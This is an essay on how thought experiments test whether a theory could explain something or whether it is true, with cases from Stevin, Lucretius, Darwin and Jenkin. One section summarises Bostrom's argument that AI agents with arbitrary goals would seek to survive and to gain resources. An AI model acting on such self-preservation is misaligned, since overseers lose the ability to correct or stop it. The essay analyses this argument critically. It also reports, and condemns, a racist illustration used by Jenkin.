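# Thought experiments as tests of what a theory can explain and of whether it is true

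## What a thought experiment can show about a theory

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone works through to assess a claim. Philosophers and physicists rely on them most, and a few are well known outside both fields. In one, Schrödinger's cat sits in a steel chamber with a flask of poison that will break if a single atom decays. In another, the trolley problem, a bystander has to decide whether to divert a runaway tram towards fewer people. The Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted introduced the term to philosophy in 1811, but philosophers paid the subject little attention until the 1980s, as Stuart, Fehige and Brown point out in *Thought Experiments* (2018).

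In one of the clearest examples, from 1586, the Flemish mathematician Simon Stevin asked whether a chain hanging over the top of a frictionless triangular block would slide. One side of the block was steeper, but the other held more links. Stevin imagined joining the two ends of the chain with extra links that hung in a curve below the block. If this closed chain slid, every link would take the place of the one ahead of it, leaving the arrangement unchanged, and the chain would go on sliding for ever. Such a perpetual motion machine is impossible, so the closed chain must stay still. The extra links hang symmetrically and pull equally on both ends. Removing them therefore changes nothing, and the original chain must stay still too.

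Stuart (2020) retells the case in *Thought Experiments* and says that in a thought experiment, someone usually sets up a scenario, "sees" what happens in it, and then draws a conclusion.

### Real experiments and what-ifs

Described that way, Stevin did what a laboratory scientist does, except that he got his result from something he already believed, that perpetual motion is impossible. He didn't need to build a frictionless block, which nobody can do. Philosophers dispute what happens at this step. John Norton holds that thought experiments are simply arguments, which rearrange or extend what the thinker already knows. James Robert Brown, his main opponent, holds that they produce a new phenomenon in the mind, which can be fairly conclusive evidence for a theory. On either account the thinker takes no new measurement, so a mistaken background belief can make the result wrong.

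The Roman poet Lucretius made such a mistake when he tried to show that space is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes his argument, in which someone throws a spear at the supposed edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge must have stopped it, and that thing is itself in space. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge and therefore goes on forever. But a circle also has no edge, and it is finite. Lucretius had assumed that whatever lacks an edge must be infinite, and repeating the thought experiment would not have corrected that assumption.

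If a claim is only that something could happen, though, an imagined case may be all the evidence anyone needs. A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine has never given a lecture with a banana in his hand, but he knows that he could, and he does not have to do it to show that it is possible.

A thought experiment is harder to distinguish from an ordinary "what if" sentence. "What if I had missed the train?" supposes something contrary to fact, and some philosophers would call that a thought experiment. Stuart and colleagues remark that, on an inclusive enough conception, planning a busy day might take several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this too broad because a thought experiment seems to need something palpable, as if the thinker saw or felt the outcome. Schlaepfer and Weber (2018), in *Thought Experiments in Biology*, also require an appeal to the imagination, so a purely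 mechanical calculation from a theory's principles would not count. They add that the imagined case has to help someone evaluate a theoretical claim, explanation or hypothesis. This second requirement seems more useful for drawing the distinction. The sentence about the train becomes a thought experiment once somebody works out what would have followed from missing it and uses that outcome to judge a claim, such as that the timetable leaves enough time to change trains.

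None of this amounts to an agreed definition, and some cases are borderline. Stuart mentions thought experiments that only raise a question, such as whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after people have replaced every plank, one by one. Others only illustrate a theory, or offer what he calls, after Schlaepfer and Weber, "hypothetical explanations". A hypothetical explanation does assess something, but it is easy to be wrong about what it assesses.

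### Three questions about a broken window

Someone comes home and finds the kitchen window broken. A burglar could have broken it, or a ball from the garden next door. We can ask whether the burglar theory could explain the broken window, whether it is true, and whether we will observe what it leads us to expect. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

We can quickly tell whether a burglar could explain the broken window by imagining someone who wants to get in and breaks the glass with a brick. We can imagine a ball breaking it too. The theory that the neighbour's piano practice broke the window fails this test, because playing a piano next door does not shatter a pane. Asking what a theory could explain therefore rules out some theories, but the burglar and ball theories both pass and may both be false, as they would be if a bird flew into the glass.

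The burglar and the ball are both *potential explanations*. *Why it doesn't matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive* (2014) gives the standard definition of a potential explanation of a fact as a hypothesis that, if true, would explain the fact. A potential explanation need not be true, or even at all likely.

A theory's *explanatory scope* is the range of things it could explain if it were true. Suppose the owner also finds an empty drawer and a muddy footprint on the sill. A burglar would explain both and a ball would explain neither, so the burglar theory has the wider scope. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, counts scope among the virtues of an explanation, along with precision and simplicity. But two theories can have the same scope and contradict each other. A burglary staged by the owner's brother would explain the window, the drawer and the footprint just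 as well as a real one.

Imagining how burglars work can't show whether a burglar really did it, because that depends on what happened in this kitchen. Evidence such as a witness or fingerprints might settle the question for the owner, but it won't amount to proof. As Lipton says of Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, the fingerprints and bloodstains never entail that Moriarty is guilty, since someone else could always have committed the crime. Lipton also separates the *likeliest* explanation, the one most probably correct, from the *loveliest*, the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. Someone who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly right but has explained almost nothing. The story of the brother, by contrast, might make sense of everything in the house, including his odd behaviour at breakfast, and still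 be false.

A *prediction* is a claim that something will be observed, stated so that it could turn out wrong. "If it was a burglar, the silver will be gone" is a prediction. "If it was a burglar, there may be other signs of it" is hardly one, because the owner could search the whole house, find nothing, and have no reason to take it back. If the silver is still there, that counts somewhat against the burglar theory but does not refute it, since a burglar might have taken fright and run. The prediction rests on two premises, that a burglar came in and that burglars take silver, and either could be wrong. Successful predictions can also mislead. Someone who blames the ball will correctly predict glass on the kitchen floor, but a burglar with a brick would have left it there too.

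### Why truth and prediction differ

Suppose a burglar did break in but got scared and left before reaching the silver. The burglar theory is then true, but the prediction drawn from it failed because the extra assumption that burglars take silver was false in this case. Other theories yield no prediction until someone supplies a missing fact.

A claim of the form "if this happens, that will follow" can be true even if its condition is never met. For example, the wiring of an alarm can make it true that the alarm will ring if anyone forces the back door. If nobody touches the door for twenty years, the alarm's silence is no evidence against the claim. Predicting that the alarm will ring this year requires a further premise, that somebody will force the door this year, and an electrician can't learn that from the wiring. Stevin's result is an example from physics. A chain on a frictionless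 block would stay still, although nobody will ever see one do so.

A conditional theory can be right or wrong even when its condition is never met. In the simplest systems of logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, but the claim about the alarm is stronger, since it concerns what *would* happen. If a mouse has gnawed through the wire, the alarm would not ring, so the claim is false whether or not a burglar ever comes. But the theory alone is not enough to predict what anyone will see.

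Other theories explain things that did happen but give little help in predicting what comes next. TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* gives the example of a meteorologist, who can explain last week's weather from its initial conditions and the laws of thermodynamics but could not have forecast it in fine detail very far ahead. Prediction is harder still for biologists studying wild populations, because they cannot isolate outside influences in advance, and their predictions do not reach much beyond the immediate short term. Both are limited by what they can know beforehand, so a poor record of forecasts is weak evidence that the laws are wrong.

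Historical sciences give a purer case, because their theories often concern a single event. Cleland, in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, cites the hypothesis that a meteorite struck the Earth at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. It explains why the rock layer that marks the end of their fossil record contains shocked quartz and so much iridium. A geologist who accepts the hypothesis cannot use it to forecast the next impact or any other future event. But a prediction is a claim about what people will observe, and that can include traces of something that happened long ago. The same geologist could predict that the layer will also contain iridium in a place where nobody has yet dug, and could be wrong. So a theory that forecasts no future events may still be testable.

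One might object that this separates explanation from prediction too sharply, a mistake Heather Douglas thinks philosophers have made. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, she argues that prediction had been largely absent from discussions of explanation for forty years, and that this weakened theories of explanation. She proposes that explanations are tools that help people generate new predictions, but she does not want to revive the old "symmetry thesis", on which every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and vice versa. Her proposal seems right, and it fits the broken window well enough, since the owner looked in the cupboard because of the burglar theory. On this view, someone who has a potential explanation has good reason to ask what else they ought to see, but they still have to check whether it is there.

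### Lennox's distinction, and arguments about AI

In 1991 James Lennox, a historian and philosopher of biology, distinguished between what a theory could explain and whether it is true in his discussion of the imaginary cases in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On his reading, as Schlaepfer and Weber report it, these thought experiments show that natural selection *can* explain such things as the appearance of new species, but not that it actually does, and Darwin did not offer them as evidence that it does. Lennox calls what they establish the theory's "explanatory potential", which means much the same as its explanatory scope. He drew the distinction for biology, and whether it works elsewhere has to be checked case by case.

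What a theory could explain matters even to someone who cares only about whether it is true. In *Reconsidering the Structure of Darwin's 'Long Argument'*, Ioannidis (2025) argues that Darwin's evidence for common descent, the theory that different species share ancestors, can properly support that theory only once the reader regards natural selection as possible in principle. If he is right, we sometimes have to ask what a theory could explain before we ask whether it is true, because the answer affects how strongly the evidence counts.

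The distinction matters for arguments about future AI because many rest on imagined systems. A reader convinced that a certain kind of system *could* behave dangerously may feel they have learned that one *will*. The two beliefs need different support and would justify different precautions.

The argument that best shows the problem starts from the idea of a *final goal*, which is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines artificial agents with odd final goals: one wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, another to calculate the decimal places of pi, and another to make as many paperclips as possible. These goals have nothing in common, but each agent will probably get further with its own if it is still running next year, so each has a reason to stay in existence even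 if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. More equipment would probably help all three too.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. In Bostrom's formulation, certain means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow puts the thesis more briefly, as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means. He also quotes the conclusion Bostrom drew from it in 2014, that the "default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is existential catastrophe. Getting from the sand-counter's reason to keep running to that forecast requires several further claims of different kinds.

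## Finding the claim that a thought experiment tests

People usually tell a thought experiment as a story, and they may not state the claim it tests until the last line, if they state it at all. Two readers can agree about everything that happens in the story and still argue about what it proves, because they have different claims in mind. It helps to take the case apart on paper first:

1. Write down the scenario, which is whatever the reader has to imagine.
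2. Write down the outcome, which is what happens in the scenario.
3. Write down the target claim, the sentence that the author wants readers to accept or reject because of the outcome.
4. Fill in the inference, meaning every step from the scenario to the outcome and from the outcome to the target claim.
5. List the assumptions that those steps need and the story does not supply.
6. Mark whether the target claim says that something could happen, would happen under some condition, does happen or will happen.
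7. Ask what the author uses the outcome for.

The philosopher Martin Bunzl, in *Bunzl on Sorensen's Thought Experiments*, reconstructs thought experiments in a similar way. He starts from a general claim, adds background assumptions and starting conditions, and looks for an unacceptable consequence. Bunzl thinks the only reliable thought experiments are simple inferences of this kind. But someone who sides with Brown against Norton, and thinks a thought experiment is more than an argument, can still use the procedure by writing out the argument that goes with it.

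### Lucretius' spear, step by step

The throw at the edge of the universe may be older than Lucretius. Stuart and colleagues mention it under the name of Archytas of Tarentum, a Greek philosopher who lived about three centuries before him. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that space has an edge, and that someone standing there throws a spear outwards.
2. Either the spear flies on or something stops it.
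3. If it flies on, there is space beyond the edge.
4. If something stops it, that thing lies beyond the edge and takes up space.
5. Either way there is space beyond the edge of space, which is absurd. So space has no edge.
6. So space is infinite.

Lucretius's target claim is that space *is* infinite, although his story only concerns what *would* happen if someone threw a spear. This difference doesn't weaken the argument here, even though nobody will ever make the throw, because Lucretius supposes that space has an edge, derives an absurdity from that and rejects the supposition.

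The mistake comes between steps 5 and 6. A good way to look for a hidden assumption is to try to imagine the earlier steps true and the conclusion false. In *Precis of Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Roy Sorensen points out that people typically test an argument this way first, and he gives an example. Nietzsche had argued for "eternal return", the idea that everything that happens must happen again, endlessly. Georg Simmel replied by imagining a universe containing only three wheels spinning on one axle. The second turns twice as fast as the first, and the speed of the third involves the irrational number pi, so the wheels never all return to their starting positions at the same time.

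The same test works on Lucretius' argument. Step 6 needs the extra premise that a space with no edge must be infinite. That premise is false, because a space could be finite and have no edge, like a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people learned to conceive of such spaces only after Lucretius' time, and that the universe might be a three-dimensional one. Someone who travelled in a straight line in such a universe could eventually arrive back where they started.

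Writing out the steps also exposes a weakness in step 4. If space did end, the spear might stop because it had nowhere further to go, and not because it had hit anything. Lucretius assumes that only an obstacle can stop a spear, which is true in ordinary experience but may not be true at an edge of space. Without that assumption, he hasn't even shown that space has no edge.

### Could, would, does and will

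The verb in the target claim determines how much the imagined case has to prove. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, had to show only that heat "could" flow by itself from something cold to something hotter. The second law of thermodynamics says this never happens. On Maxwell's theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, there is a tiny probability that it will, and some people thought this showed the theory was absurd. Maxwell imagined a small creature, now known as Maxwell's demon, guarding a door between a cold box and a hot one. It lets fast molecules into the hot box and slow ones into the cold box, so the hot box gets hotter. The case is meant to show how such a flow could happen, and it gives no reason to expect one in everyday life.

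Einstein's elevator has a stronger target claim, that gravity *does* bend light. An observer in a sealed lift cannot tell whether the lift is accelerating through empty space or standing still in a gravitational field. If the lift were accelerating, a beam of light entering from one side would appear to curve downwards as it crossed. It must therefore do the same in a gravitational field. The step from "would" in the outcome to "does" in the target claim depends on Einstein's principle of equivalence, that the laws of physics are the same in both situations. Whenever the target claim has a stronger verb than the outcome, some assumption has to justify the change, and that assumption is often the one to examine first.

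"Will" is stronger in another way, because it commits the author to a forecast. The philosopher Richard Feldman hypothesized that his students would enjoy a discussion of thought experiments, and he offered this hypothesis as a possible thought experiment. Sorensen answers in *Sorensen's Reply to Bunzl and Feldman* that, as described, it looks like a prediction supported by mental imagery. Feldman could test this prediction by holding the class.

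A claim's grammar doesn't always show whether it is meant to hold in every possible case. "Knowledge is justified true belief" has the same verb as "the kettle is hot", but a philosopher who proposes the first as a definition means it to hold in every possible case, so a single possible exception would refute it. The claim about the kettle can be true even if the kettle could have been cold.

Even with the verb marked, the same story can be used for different purposes. Schrödinger used his cat to object to Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum theory. He argued that, on this interpretation, the cat would be a mixture of living and dead until someone looked, which he found intolerable. A teacher might use the same scenario and outcome to show students how strange quantum theory is, without objecting to anything. We therefore need to know whose version we are judging before we ask whether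 "the cat experiment" succeeds.

### Sorting by role and by purpose

Philosophers have classified thought experiments in several ways, and Stuart considers it an open question what kinds there are. In 1959, Karl Popper sorted them by their relation to a theory. A *heuristic* thought experiment illustrates the theory, a *critical* one counts against it and an *apologetic* one counts in its favour. *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates* gives a heuristic example in which the sun suddenly explodes. On Newton's theory, any change in the sun's gravity would reach the Earth at once, while on Einstein's it would take about eight minutes. The example makes the difference vivid without favouring either theory. Popper accepted critical thought experiments and objected to apologetic ones, but he argued from quantum physics alone, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

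James Robert Brown's classification resembles Popper's but concentrates on thought experiments that help people choose between theories. He divides them into *destructive* and *constructive*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Brown wrote with Yiftach Fehige, describes four destructive subtypes:

- Some bring out a contradiction inside a theory, as Galileo's falling bodies do with Aristotle's.
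- Some show that a theory conflicts with other things we believe, as Schrödinger's cat does.
- Some undermine a premise. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless he can use your body for nine months. He has a right to life, but you may still unplug yourself, she argued, because a right to life isn't a right to whatever is needed to sustain it. One common argument against abortion had treated the two as the same.
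- A *counter thought experiment* is a rival imagined case that gives a different outcome and so weakens the first.

In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. Jackson says that she learns something new when she first sees a red tomato, so there must be more to know than the physical facts. Daniel Dennett responds with a counter thought experiment in which Mary is shown a bright blue banana instead. He says she would immediately realise that someone was tricking her, because a person who knew everything physical about colour would recognise that the colour was wrong. Dennett disputes Jackson's claim about what would happen rather than a step in his argument.

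Constructive thought experiments support a theory in different ways. Einstein's elevator gives a reason to accept a new result, while Newton's cannon mainly helps people understand a result they could also calculate. Newton imagined a cannon on a high mountain firing balls faster and faster. Each ball lands further away, until one falls only as fast as the Earth curves away beneath it, so it circles the Earth. The moon stays in orbit in the same way.

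The line between the two types is not sharp. Brown and Fehige list Thomson's violinist as destructive, because it breaks an argument against abortion, and also as constructive, because it shows that abortion could be permissible even if the fetus has a right to life. Both descriptions are right because Thomson has two target claims.

Sheldon Krimsky argued in 1973 that we should judge an imaginary experiment by its specific purpose. A classification by purpose has no fixed number of classes. People use thought experiments to entertain, to teach, to analyse a concept, to look for a new theory or to find evidence for one, and one thought experiment can serve several of these purposes at once. According to Katerina Ierodiakonou, whose study Stuart and colleagues summarise, ancient philosophers also used them to make people suspend judgement. This purpose does not obviously fit any of Popper's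 three classes.

### Sorensen's two refuters

Sorensen sorts thought experiments by their logical form. He holds that we can set out any of them as a paradox, a handful of statements that are each plausible but cannot all be true. A *necessity refuter* is meant to show that a claim rules out something possible, and a *possibility refuter* that a claim allows something impossible.

In the formulas, S is the claim under attack, I is something S implies, C is the imagined case and W is a weird consequence. The symbol □ means "necessarily", ◇ "possibly", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", and → "if … then". The compound symbol □→ means "if the first were true, the second would be true".

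| Line | Necessity refuter | Possibility refuter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S: the claim is true | S: the claim is true |
| 2 | S → □I: if the claim is true, I must hold | S → ◇I: if the claim is true, I could hold |
| 3 | (I ∧ C) □→ W: if I held in the imagined case, W would follow | (I ∧ C) □→ W: the same |
| 4 | ¬◇W: W is impossible | ¬◇W: the same |
| 5 | ◇C: the imagined case is possible | ◇I → ◇(I ∧ C): if I is possible, I and the imagined case are possible together |

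*Feldman on Sorensen's Thought Experiments* sets out a famous necessity refuter by Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Jones doesn't get it, but the person who does also happens to have ten coins. S is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which implies that anyone with a justified true belief must have knowledge (I). In the imagined case, Smith's belief is justified but true only by luck (C). If the definition were right, he would know something that is true only by luck (W), which seems impossible. Most philosophers give up the definition. Anyone who wants to keep it has to reject another line of the argument, for example by denying that a justified belief can be true by luck, or by insisting that Smith does know.

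Sorensen illustrates the possibility refuter with an argument against polytheism. If there is more than one god, and gods are all-powerful, then two all-powerful beings could exist together. If they could exist together, they could have a shoving match. An irresistible force would then meet an immovable object, which is impossible. So polytheism is false, at least if gods are all-powerful.

The five lines in each column look inconsistent, but Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, show that they are not. The gap is in line 3. On David Lewis's standard account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the relevant situations most similar to the actual one where A holds. But it is also true by default when no situation in which A holds is similar enough to count. Line 3 can then be true without W being possible, and all five lines can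 be true together. Mulder and Muller close the gap with one more premise:

(◇(I ∧ C) ∧ ((I ∧ C) □→ W)) → ◇W

In words, if I and the imagined case are possible together, and W would follow from them, then W is possible too. For the necessity refuter, lines 1 and 2 give □I, and adding line 5 shows that I and C are possible together. Line 3 and the new premise then give ◇W, which contradicts line 4. For the possibility refuter, lines 1 and 2 give only ◇I, but its line 5 is enough to show from this that I and C are possible together, and the rest of the argument is the same.

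Gettier can easily defend the extra premise, because beliefs that are justified but true by luck are common. Feldman remarks that we could arrange such a case tomorrow. The premise is harder to defend in Derek Parfit's thought experiments about people who split in two like amoebas. Kathleen Wilkes thinks that we would not know what to say if we met such a person. A critic who agrees with her can say that the case is too remote for claims about what would be true in it to tell us much.

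Both Bunzl and Feldman think that Sorensen's scheme is more elaborate than many cases need. Feldman once wondered whether the best available action could ever harm everyone it affects, and showed that it could by thinking of a case where the best one can do is choose the lesser of two evils. To make this case a necessity refuter, he would have to add an opponent who calls such cases impossible, and he had none in mind. Sorensen replies that he offers the scheme because it is useful, and admits that it puts thought experiments in an artificial state, like butterflies on pins. That seems a fair defence of the scheme as a way of listing possible replies, but the scheme can mislead readers about what an author was claiming, because it may supply a target that the author never had.

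### Where Lennox's distinction cuts across the others

Lennox distinguishes thought experiments by what they show about a theory. A *scope test* is a thought experiment used to check whether a theory could explain something. A *truth test* is one offered as a reason to think a theory true or false. Bunzl comes close to the idea of a scope test when he allows that thought experiments may help demonstrate a theory's range.

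A constructive thought experiment can be a scope test or a truth test. Newton's cannon is a scope test, because it shows that the force that makes things fall could also keep the moon in orbit. Whether it actually does depends on how the moon moves, which we can't learn from the imagined cannon. Darwin's imaginary wolves are another scope test, on Lennox's reading. Einstein's elevator is a truth test, because it gives anyone who accepts the principle of equivalence a reason to believe that gravity bends light.

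Destructive thought experiments divide in the same way. Gettier's case gives a reason to think a definition is false, while Leibniz's challenges what a theory can explain. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it. He said the visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that could explain perception. Sorensen objects that Leibniz expects the parts to have whatever the whole has. If Sorensen is right, the thought experiment fails, but it is still a scope test, intended to show that the theory can't explain perception.

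The table places six cases under each scheme. Popper, Brown and Sorensen did not classify all of them, so some entries show only where a case most naturally falls.

| Case | Popper | Brown | Sorensen | Purpose | Lennox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucretius' spear | Apologetic | Constructive | Possibility refuter: space could have an edge | Evidence for infinite space | Truth |
| Newton's cannon | Heuristic | Constructive | Necessity refuter: whatever falls must land | Understanding | Scope |
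| Einstein's elevator | Apologetic | Constructive | Necessity refuter: light must travel straight | Deriving a result | Truth |
| Schrödinger's cat | Critical | Destructive | Necessity refuter: Bohr's interpretation | Evidence against a theory | Truth, denied |
| Gettier's job | Critical | Destructive | Necessity refuter: a definition of knowledge | Analysing a concept | Truth, denied |
| Leibniz's mill | Critical | Destructive | Possibility refuter: a machine could think | Evidence against a theory | Scope, denied |

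None of the other labels is enough to work out the last column. The cannon and the elevator are both "constructive" and both necessity refuters, but only the elevator is a truth test. The cat and the mill are both "destructive", but they differ in the last column. Purpose comes closest, because it records what the author wanted the outcome for, but "evidence against a theory" still covers both the cat and the mill.

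A theory that fails a scope test may also be false, depending on what it claims. If minds are nothing but machinery, it must be possible to explain perception mechanically, so a sound version of Leibniz's argument would show that this theory is false. The same argument wouldn't count against the more limited claim that digestion is mechanical.

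## Judging whether a theory could explain something

In the fourth chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin asked readers to imagine some wolves in order to show how natural selection works. In natural selection, animals better suited to their surroundings leave more young, so their traits become more common. The wolves are the main example in James Lennox's "Darwinian Thought Experiments: A Function for Just-So Stories", a chapter in *Thought Experiments in Science and Philosophy* (1991). "Just-so stories" is a disparaging term for evolutionary explanations that are too easy to make up, but Lennox thought such stories had a proper use.

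### Darwin's wolves

Darwin's case runs as follows:

1. Wolves catch some of their prey by craft, some by strength and some by speed.
2. Suppose that deer, the fastest prey, become more common, or other prey becomes scarcer, in the season when wolves find it hardest to get food.
3. The swiftest and slimmest wolves then have the best chance of surviving, provided they are still strong enough to bring their prey down.
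4. Some of their young probably inherit the same build or habits.
5. The process repeats over the generations, and a new variety of wolf may form, which either replaces the old one or lives alongside it.

The target claim is that natural selection *could* produce a new variety of wolf, and Darwin seems to have claimed no more than this. Schlaepfer and Weber point out that he called such cases "imaginary illustrations" and wrote about what might or would happen. Later in the chapter, he told readers to judge whether natural selection "has really thus acted in nature" from the evidence in the following chapters. This also fits the philosopher Kenneth Waters's reading of the book's plan, in which chapter four was meant to show that natural selection was an *adequate* cause, one capable of producing new species and adaptations. The standard came from the astronomer John Herschel. Darwin used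 imagined cases for similar purposes elsewhere, including one about bees and flowers directly after the wolves, and others in his chapters on complex organs and on instinct.

Lennox gives three criteria, and he thinks that anything meeting all three is a thought experiment:

- The case involves concrete objects or processes, which give the reader "the feeling of experimentation".
- It is plausible. The events could happen "in a fairly robust sense of 'could'", and an author can usually ensure this by choosing familiar things.
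- It displays some of the essential features of the theory it is meant to support.

The wolves are concrete enough, and a hungry season is familiar. The third criterion depends on what is essential to natural selection. Radick (2023), in *That Darwin's Theory Would Have Become More Widely Accepted Immediately*, a chapter about a popular myth, lists three conditions from Darwin's own presentation. Individuals vary, only some survive to reproduce, and their young on the whole inherit the variations that helped them. The wolf story includes all three. Suppose the wolves had stretched their legs by chasing deer and passed the longer legs on to their cubs. That story would be just as concrete, and many readers in 1859 would have found it plausible, but it would not test natural selection.

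Maxwell's demon fails the second criterion, since nobody thinks a small creature could stand at a door sorting molecules. This doesn't count against Lennox, who offers the criteria as sufficient and doesn't claim that every thought experiment meets them. But a scope test like Darwin's can hardly work without a plausible case. If wolves could never face a shortage of slow prey, we would learn little from the case about what natural selection could do to wolves.

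### Kuhn on failure, Lennox on success

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn also held that thought experiments assess what a theory can explain. But according to Schlaepfer and Weber, he believed they could advance science only by exposing a theory's failure, and only during periods of crisis, when scientists' concepts come into conflict. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kuhn gives thought experiments two roles. They can disclose "nature's failure to conform to a previously held set of expectations" and, only after such a failure, suggest how to revise the theory.

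Nothing goes wrong in the wolf case, but Lennox thinks it still supports Darwin's theory, because it shows that natural selection can explain a certain kind of change. He seems right. If the story had broken down at step 4, someone who didn't know whether natural selection could produce a new variety would have learned something, so they should also learn something when it doesn't break down. But a success is less secure than a failure, because somebody may later find an obstacle that the author missed. A single obstacle that nobody can get round is enough to show that a process can't produce some effect.

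Lennox applies the same idea to adaptationism, the tendency to treat every feature of an organism as something natural selection produced for a purpose. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this tendency in 1979. Lennox replies that adaptationists at least explore how much natural selection could explain, which is worth knowing whether or not the theory is true. This reply defends adaptationists' stories only as tests of what the theory could explain.

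### Doubts about the account

Schlaepfer and Weber have several doubts about this, one of which is that the wolves aren't very imaginary. Darwin cited greyhounds as evidence that animals inherit speed, and domestic cats as evidence that they inherit a taste for particular prey. He also reported that two varieties of wolf lived in the Catskill Mountains of New York. The text at Darwin Online, which compares the editions of the *Origin*, describes one as a light, greyhound-like wolf that hunted deer, and the other as bulkier, with shorter legs, and more inclined to attack sheep. Darwin mainly imagined the process that might have produced such animals.

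Lennox thinks these facts serve to make the story more plausible. That seems a good answer for the scope test, because a claim about what could happen to wolves ought to rest on what we know about wolves. But it means that the test depends on observation. If greyhounds had turned out to have slow puppies, step 4 would have been doubtful.

The category may also be too broad. Kuhn kept it small by requiring a crisis. Without that requirement, almost any hypothetical explanation of a particular fact could count as a thought experiment, and biologists produce such explanations all the time. On Lennox's view, only the use of concrete objects or processes seems to separate a thought experiment from an ordinary theoretical argument.

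Schlaepfer and Weber then ask why concreteness should matter. Anything we handle in the mind is already abstract, unlike the objects in a laboratory. One possible reason is that a theory can only be supported by its instances. Even if that is true of observations, it may not be true of imagined cases, many of which concern a type of situation rather than a particular one.

Concrete details give a critic something to check. A reader may accept without question that "favourable variations accumulate", but may ask whom the fast wolf mates with when they have to picture the wolves. But numbers can serve the same purpose, and the best-known attack on Darwin's imaginary cases used them.

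### Jenkin's million animals

The Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin attacked Darwin's theory in *The Origin of Species*, a review with the same title as Darwin's book, published in the *North British Review* in June 1867. Jenkin was willing to grant the facts but questioned the reasoning. He divided variation into two kinds. Common variation occurs in every individual, as when some hares have longer legs or better hearing than others. A *sport* is a rare departure from the usual form, such as a child born with six fingers on each hand.

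Jenkin accepted that natural selection could work on common variation, since every generation includes enormous numbers of hares with longer legs than their parents' average. Such selection might improve hares as hares, he said, but it could not give them new organs. Half of all hares have longer tails than the average of their ancestors, but because hares don't hang by their tails, no change of circumstances is likely to breed hares with tails that grip. If a hare saved its life by doing something new, such as burrowing, Jenkin counted it as a sport. So he asked whether natural selection could spread a sport's advantage through a species.

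Suppose that a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed. An ordinary animal has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving to breed. A single sport, an animal born with a useful peculiarity, has twice that chance, or 1 in 50, so it will still most likely die before it breeds.

If it does survive, it will almost certainly mate with an ordinary animal. Jenkin assumed that the offspring would fall about halfway between their parents, an idea now known as *blending inheritance*. The sport is twice as likely to survive as an ordinary animal, its children are one and a half times as likely, and the advantage halves again whenever a descendant mates with an ordinary animal. After *n* generations a descendant's chance of surviving, compared with an ordinary animal's, is

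1 + 1/2ⁿ

Jenkin followed the family for three generations, giving each survivor 100 young:

| Generation | Born | Chance of surviving, compared with an ordinary animal's | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sport | 1 | 2 times | 1, by assumption |
| Children | 100 | 1½ times | 1½ |
| Grandchildren | 150 | 1¼ times | Nearly 2 |
| Great-grandchildren | 200 | 1⅛ times | A little over 2 |

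By the tenth generation the advantage would be less than one part in a thousand. Without Jenkin's rounding, the expected number of survivors out of ten thousand stays below two and a half in every generation.

Jenkin also told a racist story to make the point vivid. A white man is shipwrecked on an island of Black people, becomes king and has many children, but the islanders never turn white. Jenkin took the man's superiority for granted. The story is more concrete than the example of the million animals, but it adds only prejudice to the argument. This gives some support to Schlaepfer and Weber's doubt about concreteness.

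Jenkin thought that Darwin's supporters had made a mistake common in mechanics. They had shown a *tendency* towards some effect and assumed that the effect must follow, without measuring the opposing forces. For example, a submarine cable tends to untwist completely, but other forces resist this, so it untwists very little.

Biologists now make a similar point with the "Darwinian demon", an imaginary organism that Richard Law introduced in 1979. It does everything well at once, growing quickly, producing many young and never ageing. Natural selection favours both long life and large families, which raises the question of why animals don't become demons. Schlaepfer and Weber give the usual answer, which is that breeding is dangerous and uses up resources that would otherwise maintain the body, so an animal can't maximise both its lifespan and its number of young.

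### How Darwin replied, and what Mendel changed

Jenkin's objection applied to only part of the wolf passage. Darwin began with the swiftest and slimmest wolves, and each generation would have many of these. But he then discussed a slight change that benefited "an individual wolf", and a single wolf faces the odds that Jenkin calculated.

Darwin revised the passage for the fifth edition, in 1869. As Darwin Online shows, he added that he meant the slimmest individual wolves, not any single, strongly marked variation. He admitted that he had sometimes written as if single variations often survived, and he credited the article in the *North British Review* with showing him how rarely they last. Carr (2025), in *Fleming Jenkin*, reports that the article's argument bothered Darwin more than any other. Radick thinks it mainly prompted him to state more clearly what he already believed, since he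 had never given strongly marked single variations more than a minor role.

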